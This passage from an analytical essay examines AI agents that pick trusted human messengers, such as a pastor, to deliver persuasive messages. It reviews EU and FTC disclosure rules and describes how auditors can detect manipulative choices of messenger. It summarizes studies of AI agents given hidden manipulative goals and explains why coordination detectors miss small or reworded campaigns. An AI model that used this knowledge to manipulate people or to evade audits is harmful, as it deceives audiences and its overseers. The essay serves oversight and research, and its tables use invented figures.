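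These bans have applied since February 2, 2025, according to *AI Act update*, a timeline from the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation's additions to Article 5 concern AI-generated intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not manipulation.

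Article 50, which contains the Act's transparency duties, has applied since August 2, 2026. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover. Companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until December 2 to start adding machine-readable marks to the output. Listeners can't detect these marks when a pastor reads the text aloud.

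The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed reading of Article 50. The Commission approved the content on July 20 and planned to adopt the guidelines formally once translations were ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The Commission's web page, last updated on November 5, now offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted. Formal adoption doesn't make them binding on courts.

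Suppose the clinic case happened in an Irish county. If the agent wrote to the pastor itself, it would have to identify itself as an AI and name whoever it was acting for. This would protect messengers, and it would also help workers on a hiring site who can't tell whether their employer is a person. But the duty covers only direct interaction. The European Commission excludes cases where another person passes on the AI's output, so the parents listening to the pastor would get no notice. It also excludes recommender systems and behind-the-scenes decision tools, so an Irish official could have software rank every pastor in the county and then phone the top-ranked one, without Article 50 requiring anyone to mention the ranking.

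Under a separate duty, an organization that uses AI to write text must label it if the organization publishes it to inform the public about matters such as health or politics. Text counts as published when a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, so a leaflet or website qualifies but a private message doesn't. A script that is only spoken aloud probably doesn't qualify either.

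The rules are stricter for invented endorsers on video. The Commission says, for example, that a video of a realistic synthetic influencer trying out a sponsored product counts as a deepfake and needs a visible or audible label.

### Whether a human reader removes the need for a label

The duty to label AI-written text has an exemption that seems well suited to messengers. An organization can omit the label if a human has reviewed the text or it was under editorial control, and a person or body holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

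Reading the words aloud doesn't meet either condition. According to the European Commission, a reviewer must have relevant knowledge and professional judgment, examine the substance, and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling or giving quick approval isn't enough. Whoever takes editorial responsibility must hold the ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and the public must be able to find out who that is and how to contact them.

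The exemption would therefore not apply if an ordinary pastor posted the agent's script on the church website. It might apply if the pastor had been a pediatric nurse and checked every claim, and if the church or the county also took responsibility for the text. The county could qualify most easily by having one of its own doctors check the script and publishing it under the department's name. If the agent then rewrote the script for each congregation, the exemption would no longer apply, because any substantive change by an AI after the review cancels it.

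There is a good argument for this exemption. Readers mostly need someone competent to check the facts and take responsibility for them, and a doctor's review provides that better than a label does. But the review establishes only who is responsible for the content. Parents could read a thoroughly reviewed script without learning that software had chosen their pastor to deliver it, or why.

### The unpaid messenger who doesn't know

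An unpaid pastor who doesn't know that an AI is involved has almost no duties under either system. This is reasonable, because the pastor can't disclose the AI's involvement without knowing about it.

The FTC treats speakers' ignorance that they might appear in an ad as a sign that they are unbiased. In one of its examples, a restaurant asks diners for a spontaneous opinion of a new burger. If a sign on the door told them they might appear in a commercial, the restaurant must disclose that in the commercial, because they may have praised the burger to get on television. If they learned about the recording only after they answered, the restaurant needn't disclose anything, even if it pays them afterward.

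In the FTC's example, a restaurant films unsuspecting diners. The diners are probably honest, but the example doesn't address the possibility that the restaurant may have filmed forty of them and used only the three who liked the burger. An AI would be using speakers much like those diners if it looked for people who already agreed with it and nudged them to speak without paying them or revealing itself. The seller would still be liable for false claims about the product, but it isn't clear that it would be liable for hiding how it found the speakers.

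In Europe, the labeling duty falls on whoever has authority over the AI system, and the European Commission doesn't include people who merely pass on the output. It also exempts purely personal use. Article 50 would probably not require a label from the chatbot users who posted their personas' manifestos on Reddit. But if someone uses an AI on the county's behalf, the county's duties cover that use.

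Whatever legal duties exist fall mostly on the sender rather than the unwitting messenger. This leaves a gap when the sender puts another person between the AI and the messenger. If a county employee forwards the agent's script under the employee's own name, the pastor isn't interacting with an AI, so Article 50 no longer entitles the pastor to be told that one was involved.

### Procter & Gamble's mothers

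Long before any of these AI rules, Procter & Gamble recruited 600,000 mothers to talk to their friends about its products, according to Farsetta's summary of a BusinessWeek report. The company wanted them for their large social networks. Through the program, called Vocalpoint, it sent them samples, coupons and "messages mothers will want to share", but didn't tell them to disclose that they were taking part.

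According to the Los Angeles Times' *Friendly advice or secret ad?*, Procter & Gamble had 725,000 unpaid "connectors", including 225,000 teenagers. It screened them carefully and said they typically spoke to about 25 people a day, compared with five or six for most people. To promote a foaming dish soap, it gave mothers samples and literature suggesting that the soap made children want to wash dishes. The idea was that a mother complaining about chores would hear about the soap from a friend. The head of the program credited it with a 50% rise in the product's sales, though he didn't describe any comparison group.

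In October 2005 the consumer group Commercial Alert asked the FTC to investigate companies that paid people to promote products in conversation without disclosing that they were paid. The staff replied on December 7, 2006, in a letter that *Google Paid Links and the FTC Staff Letter on WOM* reproduces in full. They gave the example of a man who praises his new phone's speaker to friends who don't know the company is paying him. The staff thought that not disclosing such a payment would be deceptive unless the payment was obvious from the context. But they declined to issue new guidelines and said they would decide case by case whether to act.

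The letter dealt mainly with payment. According to a footnote, the petition hadn't made clear whether samples and coupons counted. This gap suited Procter & Gamble, which continued to say that its connectors didn't have to disclose anything because they were free to criticize the products.

That defense would be much weaker today. Under the current guides, a free product can be a material connection even if the company asks for nothing in return, and reviewers have to disclose what they received even if they can write whatever they like. A small coupon might not count, but a mother who received a product of real value would now need to mention it.

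This would be hard to enforce. If each of the 725,000 connectors talked to 25 people a day, they would have had about 18 million encounters daily, most of them in places like kitchens and school parking lots. Even a mother who said "they sent me a free bottle" would have left out that the company picked her because she talks to so many people. A woman who promoted a hair product for a similar program told the Los Angeles Times, "Now that I'm repeating it, it sounds a little weird," though she said it hadn't seemed odd at the time.

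### New York City's influencers

After Mamdani became mayor, his office began using the network of creators from his campaign to spread city news. CJR's *Mayor Mamdani’s Friendly Influencers and the Funding of Public Messaging* (2026) describes a private group on the messaging app Signal, which members say has more than 200 influencers. Members fill out a form about where they live and their interests, and then get daily updates, talking points, video clips, and offers of interviews with officials. The city doesn't pay them for this, and they choose what to cover.

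City agencies pay some influencers for particular campaigns, usually $5,000 to $20,000 each. The money goes through marketing firms, and the procurement notices don't name the influencers. The labels on the posts vary. The public hospital system uses #paidpartnership, the Campaign Finance Board uses #NYCVotesPartner, and influencers for another commission have only tagged its account. A reader could easily take "partner" as a sign of enthusiasm. In Spain, according to CJR, influencers can't use phrases such as "in collaboration with" and must state clearly that a post is paid or an advertisement.

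Officials seemed unsure what the law required. One marketing employee thought paying an influencer for something other than an advertisement was "a different thing". Another staff member said viewers were more likely to stop for an influencer's video because they didn't realize it was an ad, and called this "a little sneaky, but that's the idea".

People run this influencer network, and its messages are mostly reminders to vote, see a doctor or compost food waste. I think disclosure still matters when the message is harmless. An influencer who depends on the mayor's office for interviews has a reason to go easy on the mayor, and followers can't allow for that if they don't know about the arrangement. José Vilson, an education activist who posts about the city, told CJR that he had taken no money and preferred it that way, because it gets awkward to criticize someone who is paying you. He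 does get interviews with officials, though, and if the city were selling a product, the FTC's guides might count that access as a benefit to disclose.

Political parties run similar networks openly. *Building the New Media Infrastructure* (Rein, 2026) describes how the Democratic National Committee sends daily clips and guidance to its group of 550 creators. Anyone can read about the program, but a viewer who comes across one creator's video has no reason to look it up.

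### Whether people notice labels

Many people don't notice labels. Wojdynski and Evans (2016), in *Going Native*, showed 242 people an advertisement written to look like a news article, and varied the wording and position of the label. Fewer than one in ten recognized it as advertising. More people recognized it when the label used explicit words such as "advertising", and when it was in the middle or at the bottom instead of at the top, where readers tend to skip it. Those who recognized the advertisement generally thought less of it.

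Labels seem to have more effect when the speaker looks independent. In *This Post Is Sponsored* (2017), Boerman, Willemsen and van der Aa showed 409 people a Facebook post from either a celebrity or a brand. A sponsorship label helped people recognize the celebrity's post as advertising but made no such difference for the brand's post, presumably because they already knew the brand was advertising. People who recognized the advertising trusted the post less and were less willing to share it. A pastor is more like the celebrity than the brand, so a label that parents noticed might affect them a good deal.

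People can know about an adviser's conflict of interest and still not allow for it correctly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see it better. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate because they had warned people.

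### Does telling people make it fair?

One side of this dispute holds that openness fixes whatever was wrong with choosing the messenger. On this view, if parents know all five facts and still want to book because the pastor asked, that is their decision, and protecting them from someone they love would be patronizing. People manage with salespeople every day because they know salespeople are there to sell.

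Disclosure can also improve an agent's choice of speakers, even when nobody reads it. An agent that must publish its reason for choosing each speaker has to choose people for reasons it can defend publicly, such as "she has answered parents' questions about vaccines for ten years" rather than "they find him hard to refuse." This only works if someone outside the county can check that the published reason is the real one.

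The other side replies that knowing about pressure doesn't remove it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would have implied that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The advisers in these experiments were not people's own pastors or friends. A father whose pastor says "the county is paying me for this" may find it even harder to say no, because he would seem to be accusing the pastor of caring about the money.

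The FTC also accepts that disclosure sometimes isn't enough. If a website sells higher places in its product rankings, disclosing the payments doesn't make the rankings honest, because they determine the order. The same goes for paid reviews that have to be positive. An AI that keeps asking potential messengers until one agrees has a similar problem, unless it also reports the refusals.

Labels can also do harm. Boerman and colleagues found that people became distrustful when they recognized an advertisement, and true advertisements are as easy to recognize as false ones. Suppose full disclosure cuts the pastor's result in the clinic case from 26% to 22%, or 120 fewer bookings. Some of those parents may have realized they would have agreed only to be polite. Others may have heard "AI" and turned down a vaccine they would have wanted after thinking it over. We can't tell from the total how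 many parents were in each group, so both sides could cite it as evidence.

It seems to me the sender should still disclose the arrangement, because otherwise it decides for parents which facts about their own pastor they can handle. The fear of discrediting good advice is a reason to explain the arrangement fully, including how many people were asked and which doctor checked the script, rather than just label the message "AI" and leave parents to imagine the rest.

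The pressure needs a different remedy. Sah and colleagues found that it eased when someone other than the adviser made the disclosure, and when people could decide in private or change their minds later. The county could mail the five facts to parents a week before the talk, and the pastor could speak without asking anyone to sign up at church. Parents would book from home, without the pastor seeing who did.

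## How to detect manipulative choice of messenger

The county can mail parents the facts about who chose their pastor to give the talk and why, but somebody has to check that those facts are true. An auditor working for the county can open the agent's files and run it again, while a reporter or a suspicious parent may have only the talk itself. Where records exist, it makes sense to start with them, because a checker can use them to confirm what other methods only give reason to suspect.

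### Reading the records

The auditor should read the AI system's objective first. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss imaginary purchases or personal conflicts with an AI agent. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One version of the agent tried to help, a second had a hidden goal of steering people toward a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of goal plus a set of established psychological tactics. In the personal conflicts, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the helpful agent, 42.3% with the agent that had only the hidden goal, and 41.5% with the one that also had the tactics. For purchases, the figure was about 60% with either manipulative agent and about a third with the helpful one.

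The tactics added almost no harm. An auditor who searched the agents' instructions for tricks such as guilt trips would have caught the third agent but cleared the second, which did as much harm.

The auditor should next examine the candidates and the features the agent used to rank them. In the clinic case, this means checking whether the pastor came first because of medical knowledge, the size of the congregation or the number of funerals. The auditor should also look at who refused and whom the model ruled out by prediction, without writing to them. The auditor should then compare the agent's objective with its letter to the pastor, to see whether the pastor learned what the agent was trying to achieve.

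Records can also be wrong. On RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people, Mehta and Deshkumar found that 300 of 303 listings labeled the poster "human", including all 99 that came through software channels. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed that nobody had filled the job. The number of listings was also a poor guide to the number of workers, because a single listing could ask for 500 people. Together, the 303 listings offered 12,049 places.

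Mehta and Deshkumar identified the 99 from account codes that the site's server assigns and users can't choose. An auditor should likewise prefer data that the system generates automatically, such as payment logs and timestamps, to descriptions entered by a person or an agent.

An agent can also spread a questionable choice over several innocent-looking steps. It might get a list of clergy from one service, obituaries from another and church attendance from a third. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, argues that filters for tasks given to human workers must check for such combinations. The review also recommends measuring whether human supervisors notice a planted error. A county could easily test this by adding a plainly bad choice of messenger to the files and checking whether its auditor objects.

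### Rerunning the choice with one thing changed

Complete records may still not explain why the agent chose the pastor. It might have written "strong community ties and clear communication" whatever actually determined the ranking. The auditor can find out more by running a copy of the agent again with one fact changed, and blocking it from contacting anyone. Because a model's answers vary, each version needs many runs. Suppose 100 runs of each give these invented results:

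| What the auditor changed | Pastor | Nurse | Letter | Stopped and told staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Added evidence that the vaccine doesn't work | 91 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Removed the scores for how much parents trust each speaker | 22 | 75 | 3 | 0 |
| Required medical training | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Making the claim false reduced the pastor's share of the system's choices by 3 points, which is within the margin of error of about 7. Removing the trust scores reduced it by 72 points, with a margin of about 9. Choosing a messenger based on trust alone, whether or not the message is true, is a warning sign of manipulation.

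Either result alone could have an innocent explanation. An agent might rank the same speaker first for a good product and a bad one because that person explains everything well, although the agent should still have stopped when it read that the vaccine didn't work. The trust scores may also partly reflect years of good advice on vaccines, which is relevant. The auditor can check this by removing the part of the trust score that reflects funerals and keeping the part that reflects past health advice.

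Requiring the messenger to have medical training shows how many bookings the county would lose by choosing someone with relevant expertise. The agent predicts 240 fewer bookings if the county sends the nurse instead of the pastor. The county could still decide that the extra bookings justify sending the pastor, but it couldn't claim that nobody better qualified was available. If the agent had still chosen the pastor under this rule, that would have meant the pastor already had medical training.

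These reruns can miss a lot. Deleting the trust scores leaves the word "pastor", the length of service and the size of the congregation in the file, and a model can infer from these whom people find hard to refuse. Auditors can swap the details, so that the file lists the nurse as having conducted funerals and the pastor as having given injections, but an agent that recognizes such an absurd file as a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The developer may also have updated the model since the original choice, in which case the auditor is testing a different system.

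### Asking the messengers

Messengers can supply facts that the files leave out. An interviewer can ask who contacted the pastor, what they said about the sender, whether there was a fee, what happened if the pastor hesitated, and which parts of the script the pastor changed. People who refused to deliver the message are also worth interviewing, since they may have asked questions that the agent answered badly.

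Messengers are much less reliable at reporting whether the AI influenced them. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré et al., 2026) studied people writing their opinion of social media's effect on society. Whenever a writer paused for about two seconds, an AI with a fixed view for or against social media suggested how to continue. The researchers interviewed 19 writers right after they finished and analyzed logs from 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often started judging the AI's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then built on those suggestions. Topics the AI raised were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that the writer had accepted word for word. Yet the writers didn't notice the influence and felt fully in control, because they could always edit the text.

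*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants were unaware that the assistant was biased or had influenced them, and their attitudes moved toward the AI's position whether or not the researchers warned them about the bias. A pastor who worked on a draft with the agent might therefore sincerely say, "It only helped with the wording," even if it had shifted the pastor's views. Warning the pastor in advance may not prevent that shift.

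Bhat and colleagues found a better way to ask: during the interview, they went through a replay of each writing session, using a tool they had built to show every suggestion and what the writer did with it. An auditor with the drafting logs could do the same with the pastor. It seems best to ask for the pastor's own account before playing back the session, because the differences between the two show what the pastor hadn't noticed.

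A messenger's suspicion is better evidence about manipulation than a messenger's satisfaction. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, between 76% and 87% of people found the manipulative agents helpful, so a pastor's saying that the agent was helpful is weak evidence that it was honest. In the purchasing decisions, 13% of people whose agent had only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, as did 29% of people whose agent also had manipulative tactics. Nobody said this about the helpful agent. The auditor should take it seriously if several pastors independently say that something felt off, but a lack of such reports is very weak evidence that there was no manipulation.

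### When there are no records

An outsider who can't see any files can compare what supposedly independent speakers say and when they say it. Researchers have developed this approach mostly on Twitter, to find groups of accounts that a government or company secretly runs.

In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) linked accounts that did the same thing within a minute of each other, such as posting identical text or sharing the same web address. They set no time limit for reposts within a group. They then trained software to tell ten state-backed campaigns from four ordinary groups: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academics and a random set of users. When the software had been trained on earlier activity from the same campaigns, up to 98.5% of its alarms were correct. On campaigns and groups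 that weren't in its training data, at most 64.1% were correct, and that maximum fell to 44.5% when campaigns made up a smaller share of the data.

The software wrongly flagged members of Congress as a secret campaign around the 2019 State of the Union address and again when the president declared a national emergency that February. It made the same mistake with members of Parliament on Remembrance Sunday. These politicians were reacting to the same event at the same time, as pastors would after a measles outbreak at a local school or a letter from their bishop. Open campaigns produce the same pattern, because hundreds of creators who receive the same daily talking points will write similar posts.

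False alarms are a bigger problem when hidden campaigns are rare. Suppose 1,000 groups of speakers discuss vaccines in a month, and a hidden sender has arranged 10 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the hidden campaigns and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary groups will raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms will be correct.

Investigators can't infer a group's purpose from how closely its members coordinate. In the data from *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021), looking for the most tightly synchronized community would have led an investigator to protesting activists. Another community had the second-lowest coordination of all those studied, but its more coordinated members spread more propaganda.

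*Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) tested the statistics behind these methods on 26 known operations. It measured how much closer in time two accounts acted than chance would explain, using four definitions of chance. One of the simplest spreads each account's actions evenly over the period when it was active, while another allows for everybody reacting to a popular post at once. Depending on the definition, theory predicted easy detection in 36% to 84% of cases. The software also found a suspiciously dense cluster in almost every case. Under one definition, theory predicted that detection was impossible in six cases, yet all six produced a statistically significant cluster. None of those clusters matched the real operation better than chance.

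Their mathematics also shows why small groups of messengers are hard to find. Let *p* be the probability that two independent accounts would act as close together as a given pair did. The pair's score is −ln *p* − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. The signal strength of a hidden group is the average score of the pairs within it. For a group of *k* accounts among *n*, one standard fast method works once the signal strength exceeds about:

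√*n* ÷ (*k* − 1)

The detection threshold is about 0.7 for 100 recruited pastors among 5,000, and 7.9 for ten. In the real operations, the average signal was between 0.4 and 3.4, depending on how chance is defined, so this method would usually miss a group of ten. Comparing speakers would find nothing in the clinic case, because a single pastor has nobody to coordinate with.

Even these results may be too optimistic. The simplest definitions of chance recovered the known groups best, and Iannucci and colleagues suspect that this reflects the data. Platforms may mostly catch operations that don't hide their timing, so better-hidden ones would be missing from the list. An AI can also hide shared wording by writing a different script for every speaker. Hiring real people makes detection harder still. Mehta and Deshkumar found listings that bought social media activity from workers for a median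 of $1 each, and they point out that it looks just like ordinary activity.

Shared mistakes are probably a better clue to a common source than shared wording. Ten pastors may all say that measles is dangerous because it is true. If all ten give the same wrong opening hours for the clinic, they probably got them from the same source. That source could be a county press release, so the next step is to ask the pastors where they got the information.

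### Running a disclosure experiment

The county can also test directly whether parents object to how it chose the pastor. Suppose it divides 1,500 parents at random into three groups of 500 and writes to each before the talk, with these invented results:

| What the letter said about the choice | Bookings | Share who booked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 130 | 26% |
| Staff chose the pastor because parents trust the pastor | 120 | 24% |
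| An AI chose the pastor because parents trust the pastor | 85 | 17% |

The gap between the first and last groups is 9 points. Its margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 500 + 0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 500) ≈ 5.1 points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 4 to 14 points, and the county can be fairly confident that the third letter reduced bookings.

A drop in bookings alone doesn't prove manipulation. The second group also learned that the county had picked the pastor for being trusted, and its bookings fell by only 2 points. The other 7 points appeared when the letter said that an AI had made the choice. Most of the drop therefore seems to be a reaction to the AI's involvement rather than to the selection, and parents who refuse anything that involves an AI may be turning down a fair request.

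The 2-point estimate is uncertain, with an interval from about −3 to 7 points. Reducing the margin of error to ±2 points would require about 3,600 parents in each group, but the whole campaign covers only 3,000.

In experiments, labels that mention an AI have made little difference to how persuasive a message is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found this among 1,601 Americans who read policy messages. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found the same for a chatbot, which raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterward, so they hadn't just overlooked it. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce its effect, according to the paper's subtitle.

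By that standard, a 7-point drop from mentioning an AI would be surprising. But those labels identified the writer of a text or the other party in a chat. Learning that software picked your pastor to deliver its message is more personal, and nobody seems to have measured how people react to that.

A better experiment would vary the chooser and the reason separately. Two groups would read that staff chose the pastor, one that the pastor was chosen for being trusted and the other for knowing about vaccines. Two more groups would read the same reasons, but with an AI making the choice. If parents mainly dislike the AI's involvement, bookings will be lower in both AI groups. If they mainly dislike the use of their trust, bookings will be lower in both groups that read about trust.

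The county also needs a comparison letter that carries some other fact about the talk, because any extra paragraph might put people off. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* used a similar design with 2,144 Americans who were about to discuss economics with ChatGPT. One group saw a blank screen first. Another read that AI models have biases which companies try to correct, without being told which side those biases favor. The last two groups read a milder or stronger warning that the model leaned toward the party they opposed. The researchers could use the second group to separate the effect of hearing about bias at all from the effect of hearing that it favored the other side.

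The experiment can also miss real manipulation. A parent who can't bear to disappoint the pastor may book no matter what the letter says, so bookings could stay at 26% in every group even if many parents booked because of pressure. Some parents in the first group will also hear about the AI from a neighbor, which would shrink the gap between the groups.

The county owes the parents in the first group an explanation afterward anyway. If it explains before their appointments and lets them cancel online, it can count how many of the 130 change their minds and ask them why. It would probably learn more from those answers than from the original gap.

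### What Google DeepMind measured

Companies can also test a model for manipulation before releasing it. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published an unusually large test of this kind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). It included nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and covered public policy, investments and health supplements.

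Some participants chatted with one of two versions of the model, both with a hidden goal. One had instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perception. The other had instructions not to deceive participants or make things up. A third group had no AI and read cards with arguments for one side.

The researchers measured how often the model used any of eight manipulative cues, and whether people changed their beliefs or acted on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. They counted the cues only in the policy conversations, where the model used them in 30.3% of replies when instructed to and 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The table gives the odds that people who started on the other side switched to the model's side, relative to people who read the cards. A figure above 1 means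 the model changed more minds than the cards did.

| Subject | Told to use manipulative cues (95% interval) | Hidden goal only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
| Finance | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Health | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |

In finance, 35% of people switched sides after reading the cards, compared with 65% and 62% after talking to the two versions of the model. Behavior changed less. The share who staked an extra bonus on their chosen investment rose from 52% to 62% and 60%. In public policy, the share who donated part of a bonus rose from 12% to 15% with either version, but that increase could be due to chance.

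Using more cues did not reliably make the model more persuasive. In the policy conversations, the model used cues more than three times as often when told to, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any measure of belief or behavior. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to be persuaded where it disparaged some group or raised doubts about other sources of information. These are only correlations. A model may appeal to guilt when it is already failing to persuade someone, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

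Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only for public policy, so their study can't show how the two measures relate in finance or health. In health, the version instructed to manipulate did change more minds than the other version. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

Cues are difficult to count. The AI model that counted them agreed with experts on 94.8% of clear examples but with human raters on only 57.3% of hard ones. When the researchers replaced the participants with simulated people, the rate of replies with cues rose to 64.5% for one version and 22.3% for the other. An auditor who reruns the clinic agent with a simulated pastor should expect similar distortions.

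The cards changed minds more often in health than in the other subjects, which may partly explain why the model looked weak there. The health cards presented their arguments as reviews from a focus group, whereas the finance cards cited analysts and the policy cards cited search results. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have appealed to people more. If so, the apparent source of a message affected the study's results, even though the study wasn't designed to test this.

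A search for manipulative cues might find nothing wrong in the clinic case. The script makes true statements about measles, and it contains no guilt trips because the choice of speaker already appeals to the parents' gratitude.

### Letting a model choose the speaker

Akbulut and colleagues tested only conversations between one person and the model, so the model had no human messenger to choose. The same is true of Sabour and colleagues' experiment and of Hackenburg and colleagues' contests between AI and expert persuaders. Sasaki and Inaba came closer, but the companion in their experiment was another AI, and the researchers assigned it. Software did choose human messengers in the HIV projects in Los Angeles and China, but those trials measured health behavior, not manipulation.

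No published test appears to give a model a persuasive goal, let it pick a human messenger, and measure both the choice and its effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists informed consent to agent clients and the manipulation of reputations among the questions that still need a research program.

Such a test could use groups whose members already know each other, such as choirs and running clubs. Several members of each group would volunteer to speak. The researchers would test how much each volunteer knew about the subject and privately ask the other members how much they trusted each volunteer and how hard it would be to say no to them. The model would be given these results, a claim and an objective, and would choose a speaker. Half of the claims would be false but harmless, perhaps about invented products like the supplements in the DeepMind study.

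A coin toss would then decide whether the model's choice or a randomly picked volunteer gave the talk, using the same script. The volunteers would know that an AI had written it and that some claims were false, and they could check it, change it or refuse. Everyone would learn the truth at the end of the session. Suppose belief in the claims rose by these invented amounts:

| Who spoke | True claims | False claims |
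|---|---|---|
| Random volunteer | 8 points | 4 points |
| Model's choice | 11 points | 10 points |

When the model chose the speaker, the audience's belief in true claims rose by 3 points and its belief in false claims rose by 6, compared with a random speaker. This shrank the audience's preference for true claims over false ones from 4 points to 1. A model that picked knowledgeable speakers should widen that gap, because those speakers would notice the false claims and refuse to make them. The researchers could then repeat the test with an objective that rewards understanding, to see whether the model picks different people.

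The test would probably understate the danger from unwitting messengers, since ethics would require the researchers to warn the volunteers. Members of a running club are also usually less close to each other than members of a congregation. The test would need many clubs, because everyone in a club hears the same speaker.

In the first half of the test, the model only names a speaker, so it doesn't need an audience. A company could run this half thousands of times before releasing a model, using clubs where the most trusted volunteer is not the best-informed one. But DeepMind found that how often a model tries to manipulate people poorly predicts whether it succeeds, so the company would still need real listeners to learn how the model's choice of speaker affects them.

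## Judging cases

An auditor who has read the agent's files, rerun its choice and talked to the pastor still has to reach a verdict. Five questions cover most of what matters:

1. Is every person presented real, and is every statement true?
2. Do the audience's reasons for trusting the messenger bear on the claim?
3. Does the messenger know whose message it is and why the sender chose them, and can they refuse without being punished?
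4. Could the audience learn how the sender chose the messenger without feeling wronged?
5. Would the AI have chosen differently if the claim were false, or bad for the audience?

These questions are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to check. A reporter can find out whether a person exists, but answering the last question usually requires the AI's records and many reruns.

There is no agreed standard to compare this list with. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The closest published list is Baker and Martinson's 2001 TARES test for advertising and public relations. According to the Page Center's *The TARES Test*, it requires a true message, an authentic persuader, respect for the audience, a fair appeal and regard for the common good. But the test covers only one persuader.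 A sincere pastor could pass as authentic while the county and its agent stayed hidden, so a list for messengers also has to cover what the pastor knew and how the agent chose the pastor.

### Which failures decide a case

Presenting an invented person or institution as real, or lying about something that matters to the decision, is enough to make a case unacceptable. One example is the fake Israeli think tank in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). An honest mistake does not by itself make a case unacceptable, as long as the sender corrects it.

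Deceiving the messenger about who is behind the message, or punishing them for refusing, is also enough to put the sender in the wrong, even if the audience benefits. Leaving out a lesser detail, such as who else was on the shortlist, counts against the sender but does not decide the case.

Each of the other failures is too common to decide a case by itself, but all of them together are enough. People often listen to speakers they happen to like, some parents would be upset by any mention of AI, and a mailing list works equally well for true and false messages. When all the failures occur together, the audience trusts the speaker for reasons unrelated to the claim, the AI would have used that trust for a false claim too, and the listeners don't know this but would object if they did. Nothing in the arrangement makes their beliefs depend on whether the claim is true.

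*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) takes a looser approach in its taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots. The features it lists include a hidden objective the user has no reason to suspect, an exploited weakness, and tailoring to the individual. An action doesn't need all of them to count as manipulation, and the taxonomy is meant to help measure how far the action undermines a person's agency. That suits research, but an official has to approve or reject a plan, so some failures must be enough on their own to reject it.

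A finding of manipulation doesn't settle whether the sender was justified. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. They argue that manipulation always harms the process, because it undermines people's ability to deliberate, but causes a harmful outcome only if it works and leaves them worse off. So a good result can't turn manipulation into fair persuasion, though it might excuse it. In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues also leave some room for excuses. They don't include manipulation among Claude's absolute prohibitions, although they want honesty to work almost like one.

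They also list factors that affect how much weight a possible harm should get, including its severity and reversibility, how many people it affects, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. Most of this carries over to messengers. Little is at stake when a choir sends its most charming member to borrow folding chairs, so it doesn't need to go through five questions. Failures weigh more in an election, because a parent can cancel an appointment but can't take back a vote. High stakes are a reason to get a true message heard, but they also make a false one more damaging, so they don't excuse skipping the checks.

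Relying on trust that has nothing to do with the message is a more serious concern when the audience is vulnerable. A calm reaction to disclosure is also less reassuring, because someone who depends on the messenger may not feel able to object.

Scale matters because an AI repeats its behavior. Askell and colleagues treat Claude's decisions as policies rather than individual choices, since many people send it similar requests. An agent that has learned to use gratitude in one congregation will use it wherever it works, so a failure that would be trivial in one church becomes serious when it is repeated in a thousand.

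### An aging father's driving

A daughter tells an AI assistant that her 82-year-old father has scraped two parked cars since the spring and gets angry whenever she mentions it. The assistant replies that her father is more likely to stop driving if his family doctor tells him to, and drafts a message to the doctor. Here the assistant and the daughter are together the sender, the doctor is the messenger and the father is the audience.

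The suggestion is fair, mainly because a doctor can examine the father and reach a different conclusion, perhaps that he needs new glasses. If he is a safe driver, a competent doctor will say so and the daughter's plan will fail, as it should. The doctor also knows who is asking and can decline the request.

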